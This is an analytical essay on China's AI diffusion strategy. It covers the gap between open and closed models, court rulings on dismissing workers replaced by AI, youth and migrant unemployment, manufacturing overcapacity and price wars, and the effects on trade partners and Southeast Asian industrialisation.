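China may not need to lead if its firms can have a model nearly as good as the best one within a few months of its release. Open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with closed ones. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

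Factories also need the newest models less than software companies do. Only 10.6% of larger Chinese manufacturers use large models to change how they work, and a three-month lag matters little to the rest. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, forecasts that open models will spread most in repetitive automation, which includes much of what factories want from AI.

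In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. On this view, a country whose firms have reorganised around a slightly older model would gain more than one whose firms have the best model but have changed little. The researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

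Others expect the leaders to pull away, because AI systems that help design and train their successors could speed up progress, and a laboratory with better models and more chips would benefit first. The gap in points could then widen even if the lag in days stayed the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 and 93 days behind the frontier, so the leaders were gaining roughly 10 points a month. If automated research doubled that pace and Chinese laboratories stayed three months behind, the gap would grow to about 60 points. To keep it at 31, they would have to halve their lag despite having fewer chips.

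The leaders could also keep their best models to themselves. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A discovery like this could matter a great deal to a government even if no factory used the model that made it. Ding limits his theory to economic growth for a similar reason, and the case for following rather than leading is much weaker for military and intelligence uses.

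Keeping models in-house might also make them harder to copy. American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training on their models' output. According to 佘, Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own architectural changes, and K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences. That is evidence against the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, but one model isn't enough to tell how much distillation helps. Moonshot may also have used output it collected earlier. If distillation matters, Chinese laboratories would fall further behind once American companies stopped selling access to their best models.

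Interconnects describes a middle position, in which closed models keep making new, valuable tasks possible and open models then make the same tasks cheap, so open models are always catching up. Customers who need the hardest tasks done keep paying for the leading model, while others wait for cheaper open ones. Closed laboratories may also gain from training on user feedback, which developers receive less of when they give their models away.

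Chen replies to those who expect the leaders to pull away by arguing that capability does not turn into deployment by itself. He told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that "having the model is not the same as having the robots." A model that understood the physical world would help humanoid makers a great deal, but they would still need factories, suppliers and customers. He expects progress in models and in diffusion to reinforce each other.

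Chen's argument is strong for robots and steelworks, where firms have to install equipment and test it safely. It is weaker for work done entirely on computers, because a company can switch to a better model in an afternoon. Both Chen's argument and Ding's theory would weaken if frontier models did much of the work of fitting AI to each firm.

Those who think China only needs to follow the American frontier would have to show that firms using a model several months old gain nearly as much as similar firms using the newest one. They would also have to show that Chinese laboratories can keep up if American progress accelerates and the best models stay private. A stable gap between Chinese and American models on public tests does not establish either claim.

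People who expect the leaders to pull away would need to show that the gap widens over several generations of models, including unreleased ones, and that the cause is automated research rather than American companies' much larger spending on data centres. They would also need to show that the extra capability reaches the economy or gives the leader a lasting military advantage. A laboratory could widen its lead by using a far better model only to build the next one, which would not make American factories more productive.

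## Who bears the costs at home and abroad?

A factory that adopts AI may need fewer inspectors, which would hurt workers. It may also add goods to a market that already has too few buyers, which would hurt rival manufacturers in China and abroad. The Chinese government has proposed remedies for both problems but has barely tested some of them.

### Can an employer replace a worker with AI?

A man surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a Beijing technology company since 2009. In 2024 the company switched to automated collection, abolished his department and dismissed him. It relied on Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Liu won at arbitration, and two courts upheld the award, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).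 The city's labour bureau published the decision as a "typical case" in December 2025.

The arbitrators reasoned that an objective change must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces a company to move. This company had chosen AI to stay competitive, so it was passing an ordinary business risk on to Liu. Huanqiu reported that the arbitrators said employers should first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post.

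Courts in other cities have since reached similar conclusions. In Hangzhou, a quality supervisor at an AI company lost his job after refusing a new one that paid 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. The court did not consider a 40% pay cut a reasonable offer, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). A Guangzhou company that eliminated a graphic designer's job could not prove that it had discussed anything except severance, according to 南方都市报's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌* (2026). In Yantai, in Shandong province, a company replaced a cashier with finance software and judged the cashier unfit for its vacancies before talks began. The company's trade union objected, and the court awarded the cashier a further 78,000 yuan, according to 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026).

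These decisions do not ban employers from replacing people with AI. A judge in the Guangzhou case said that each dispute depends on whether the technology has permanently eliminated a job in a way the employer could neither foresee nor resist. Taylor Wessing notes that companies can still end contracts by agreement or make redundancies under Article 41, which lists major technological innovation as a ground. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) compares model cases to American precedent, but model cases guide other Chinese tribunals without binding them.

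The penalty is also modest. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully must pay double the normal severance. The Guangzhou designer received an extra 35,000 yuan. That is a little over four months' wages, judging by the month's pay the company had given in place of notice. If software does most of a designer's work for a small fee, a company could pay the penalty and still save money within a year.

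The State Council's General Office went further in October 2026, with guidelines that set 18 tasks for protecting and creating jobs, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The office wants employers to use AI first where workers are scarce or conditions dangerous, and to be cautious in labour-intensive industries. The full text, published by 第一财经, encourages companies to try a "buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them change jobs. Officials must assess the risk to jobs when they review certain AI projects in fields that require market-access approval, but they have more discretion elsewhere.

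Courts have enforced the duty to consult workers, but the buffer period is voluntary and too new to have results. Liu Qingfeng, a technology entrepreneur and member of the national legislature, has proposed government insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). The only commitment in the October guidelines on benefits for displaced workers is to pay existing unemployment insurance on time and in full.

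### How much youth unemployment does AI cause?

In October 2026, unemployment in Chinese cities was 17.2% among people aged 16 to 24, 7.3% among those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% among those aged 30 to 59 (东方财富网, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). The youth rate varies with the school year. It was 14.9% in June, before most of the year's 12.7 million graduates had started looking for work (ChinaTechNews, *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads*, 2026), and had reached 18.9% by August (Haberler, *Çin'de 16-24 yaş grubunda genç işsizlik oranı eylülde yüzde 18'e geriledi*, 2026). Cheng's *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026) described the summer's figure as a record, but only for a series that leaves out students. An older series that included them had passed 20%.

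Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of this is due to AI. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, thinks companies are using AI mainly as a reason to hire fewer entry-level workers, and that most are not dismissing existing staff, according to Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026).

A ShanghaiTech University study of more than 700 million job adverts supports her. The researchers compared hiring for work that AI can do with hiring for a control group of work that it hardly affects. Demand for the exposed work was 2.6% lower than expected from the control group in 2024, 30.1% lower in 2025 and 16.9% lower in early 2026, according to the university's announcement in Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But ‘Job Disappearance’ Is False Proposition* (2026). Jobs requiring one to three years' experience were most affected.

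The researchers warn that these percentages are not the share of jobs lost to AI. A weak economy may cut demand for clerks and telemarketers more than demand for nurses, in which case part of the difference between them would be due to the slump rather than AI. The job adverts they studied also cover blue-collar work and small towns poorly, so the study offers little evidence about factories.

The timing suggests AI did not start the problem. The older measure of youth unemployment passed 20% before 2024, when by ShanghaiTech's measure AI had hardly affected hiring. In April 2026 economists at the American bank Citigroup still thought little of the potential impact had appeared, although they estimated AI could eventually displace 70 million Chinese workers, according to The Star's *Unemployment spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads* (2026). AI has probably worsened an existing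 shortage of entry-level jobs since 2025.

Fang, Lin and Liu (2026) reported a more hopeful finding in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*. Wages rose by about 0.2% to 0.3% for every extra 1,000 AI job postings in a city, with the gains going to women. But their wage data end in 2022, and they measured recruitment for AI work, which could be high in a city before any of its offices used AI in place of staff.

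The dismissal rulings do not protect graduates whom companies never hire. Employers who expect to have to retrain or reassign staff may also be more reluctant to hire junior accountants.

### Who counts the migrants?

Factories in China's richest cities rely on migrants without a local *hukou*, the household registration that determines where a person can use public services. Hao Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that officials in these cities have, in theory, no formal political responsibility for such workers. If AI displaces them, the officials who promoted the technology may not face the consequences. Chen also thinks Chinese officials have inherited the view, dating back to the May Fourth Movement of 1919, that technology is progress, so they look for new industries before they consider job losses.

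Many migrants who lose their jobs return to their villages and probably disappear from the official unemployment figures, The Star reported. Those figures don't show higher unemployment among migrants. In October 2026, the rate was 5.2% among city residents with local registration, 4.9% among those registered elsewhere and 4.8% among rural migrants, according to 凤凰网's *国家统计局：就业形势总体稳定，城镇调查失业率下降* (2026).

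Suppose a city has 1,000 migrants in its labour force, 48 of them unemployed, and a factory dismisses another 50. If all 50 stay, migrant unemployment rises from 4.8% to 9.8%. If 25 of them go home, it rises only to about 7.5%, although the same number of people have lost their jobs. The low official rate is therefore weak evidence against Chen.

The October guidelines weaken one part of his argument, because the central government now asks officials to monitor AI's effect on jobs. But the guidelines don't change local governments' incentives. Cities still compete to report the most AI scenarios, and a frank assessment of job losses could delay the projects they want to count.

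China's ageing population is the main argument for continuing anyway. Gruzer cites a World Health Organization estimate that people over 60 will make up 28% of the population by 2040, and expects robots to ease labour shortages in textiles and farming. Chen doubts that a shrinking workforce will leave enough jobs for the people AI displaces. He expects AI to disrupt administrative, analytical and junior professional work more than the work of carpenters or electricians.

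Gruzer and Chen are mostly describing different workers. A robot that replaces a retiring welder need not put anyone out of work, but the welder's retirement does not help a graduate who trained as an accountant. In the ShanghaiTech data, demand held steady in manufacturing, care work and equipment maintenance while it fell in accounting and telemarketing. Some factory jobs are also at risk, as BOE's cuts to its inspection staff show. The ageing argument is strongest where employers cannot find people, which is where the State Council wants AI introduced first. The council has no published evidence yet that companies are following that order.

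### From local targets to price wars

Overcapacity often starts with decisions that make sense to each city. Beijing names a priority industry, and many cities want a producer of their own. Cheap loans, cheap land and guidance funds with local-reinvestment rules make it easier to build, so each city can back a plant much too large for local demand.

Suppose Chinese buyers want 10 million electric motorbikes a year and ten cities each back a plant that can make 1.5 million. Together the plants can make 15 million, so a third of their capacity is idle. Each plant has fixed costs of 3 billion yuan a year, and each motorbike costs another 6,000 yuan in parts and labour. If the plants share the market equally, each sells a million motorbikes and has to charge 9,000 yuan to break even.

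One plant then cuts its price to 8,500 yuan, fills its production lines and earns a profit of 750 million yuan. Its rivals have to match the price or lose their customers. Once they all do, each plant is back to a million sales and loses 500 million yuan. Any of them can again do better by cutting its price further. Selling at any price above 6,000 yuan leaves a plant better off than stopping production, so the cuts can continue long after every plant is losing money.

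The weakest plants would normally close, but a city that owns shares in a plant and depends on it for jobs has reasons to keep it open, which preserves the excess capacity. Strong household demand could absorb some of the output, but Chinese households saved 38% of their disposable income in the first quarter of 2026, the highest rate for that quarter in three years. Companies therefore look for buyers abroad.

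Factory growth in China does less for household spending than growth in the rest of the economy. Industry produces around 30% of GDP but employs only 20% of workers, according to Julian Evans-Pritchard of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in The Star. A yuan of industrial output therefore supports a little under 60% as many jobs as a yuan of output from other sectors. If AI lets factories produce more with fewer people, their growth will do even less for household spending unless they lower prices or raise wages enough to make up for the lost jobs.

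The electric car industry went through much of this sequence, and most of the companies that entered it in the late 2010s have closed. Buyers got cheap cars, while investors, workers and local governments bore the cost of the failures.

### Are robots next?

Chen sees the same competition forming among humanoid makers, and much of the evidence fits. Local governments have supplied capital, many companies have entered the market, UBTECH has built far more capacity than its sales so far require, and rental prices have already dropped.

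An export surge has not yet followed, and AI chips show the opposite pattern, with demand exceeding supply and prices rising. The sequence also needs a product that many people want to buy, and humanoid robots may fail because they are not useful enough, before they are ever oversupplied.

AI can add to overcapacity in ordinary goods too. A factory that uses AI to speed up a production line has more to sell, and if all its rivals do the same, customers receive most of the savings through lower prices.

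### The campaign against involution

Chinese officials call this kind of ruinous competition "involution". Their campaign against it is meant to stop firms from wiping out each other's profits through price cuts and cities from paying for duplicate factories. The 15th Five-Year Plan also makes a "unified national market" a core objective. According to DiPippo and colleagues, this means common rules for procurement and competition across provinces, which would make it harder for a city to favour its own producer.

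Beijing has cut capacity before. From 2016 it ordered steel and coal producers to close plants. Many of those producers were state-owned and made similar products that officials could count by the tonne, whereas humanoid robot makers are mostly private firms with very different designs. So far the government has warned these firms about making too many similar products, but it is still expanding its support for the industry.

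Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that a policy built on entrepreneurial local governments could waste a great deal unless they coordinate. Central coordination, however, would leave cities less room for the experiments that have helped Chinese industry. Chen expects any real correction to come as a political signal from the top and thinks outsiders will struggle to predict when. A signal to slow down would also have to compete with the 2027 and 2030 targets for AI.

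### The surplus and the tariffs

China sells far more to the world than it buys. Chen's interviewer for the Rajawali Foundation put the trade surplus at $1.4 trillion. DiPippo and colleagues estimate the surplus in manufactured goods alone at about 10% of GDP, or roughly $2 trillion. The manufacturing surplus is larger because China spends part of what it earns from manufactures on imported commodities.

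Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have manufacturing surpluses of a similar size relative to their economies, but China's economy is so much larger that other countries have never had to absorb a surplus this big. Weak prices in China add to the pressure on those countries. If Chinese prices stay flat while foreign prices rise by 10% and the exchange rate stays the same, Chinese goods become about 9% cheaper relative to foreign ones, even if no company improves its product.

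Other governments' most visible response has been tariffs on Chinese electric cars. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff to 100%, and the European Union added duties of up to 35.3% to its usual 10%. The European duties are meant to offset subsidies, so investigators had to estimate how much support each carmaker had received. That would be harder for a robot maker whose main help came from a state fund buying its shares, because investigators would need to judge whether a private investor would have paid the same price.

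The government's stated answer is to sell more at home. Fu Linghui, the spokesman for the National Bureau of Statistics, promised to raise incomes and increase consumption, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). Beijing has tried this through trade-in subsidies, which now cover products with AI. But the 250 billion yuan set aside for 2026 is about 0.2% of GDP, while the manufacturing surplus is about 10% of GDP. The subsidies also do more to encourage purchases of manufactured goods than to raise incomes.

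### Compete with Chinese factories or host them?

Vietnam and Indonesia have hoped to industrialise as China did, by attracting factories with lower wages. Automation in China reduces that advantage. Suppose a product costs 100 yuan to make in China, including 20 yuan of labour, and 90 yuan in Vietnam, where wages are half as high. If Chinese factories halve their labour with machines that cost 4 yuan per product, their cost falls to 94 yuan and Vietnam's cost advantage shrinks from 10 yuan to 4. A Vietnamese factory that installed the same machines would save only 1 yuan per product, because its wages are lower.

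Chen thinks it is too early to tell how far this will go, since Chinese companies will first refine these systems at home over the next two or three years. He recommends that Southeast Asian governments invite Chinese robotics and AI companies to build factories, train people and pass on know-how, as China did with Japanese, Korean, American and European investors. He sees a partial model in Vietnam, which attracted Chinese electronics firms during the US-China trade war.

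Hosting foreign factories has drawbacks that China did not face to the same degree. China could offer foreign companies access to its enormous market in return for their knowledge, while Vietnam has much less to bargain with. A highly automated plant also employs fewer people than the electronics and clothing factories that made earlier industrialisation so valuable to poor countries. DiPippo and colleagues add that Beijing aligns overseas investment with its own industrial priorities, and that its Belt and Road infrastructure programme ties partner countries to Chinese equipment and standards.

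These problems make the terms of investment more important than the number of factories. A host country that trains its own technicians can keep some of the benefit if the investor leaves, which is similar to Ding's argument about skill infrastructure. Local engineers can also adapt open-weight models without permission from a Chinese or American supplier. Chen expects smaller countries to choose American technology, Chinese technology or a mixture, but new US licence rules for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries may make a mixture harder to maintain.
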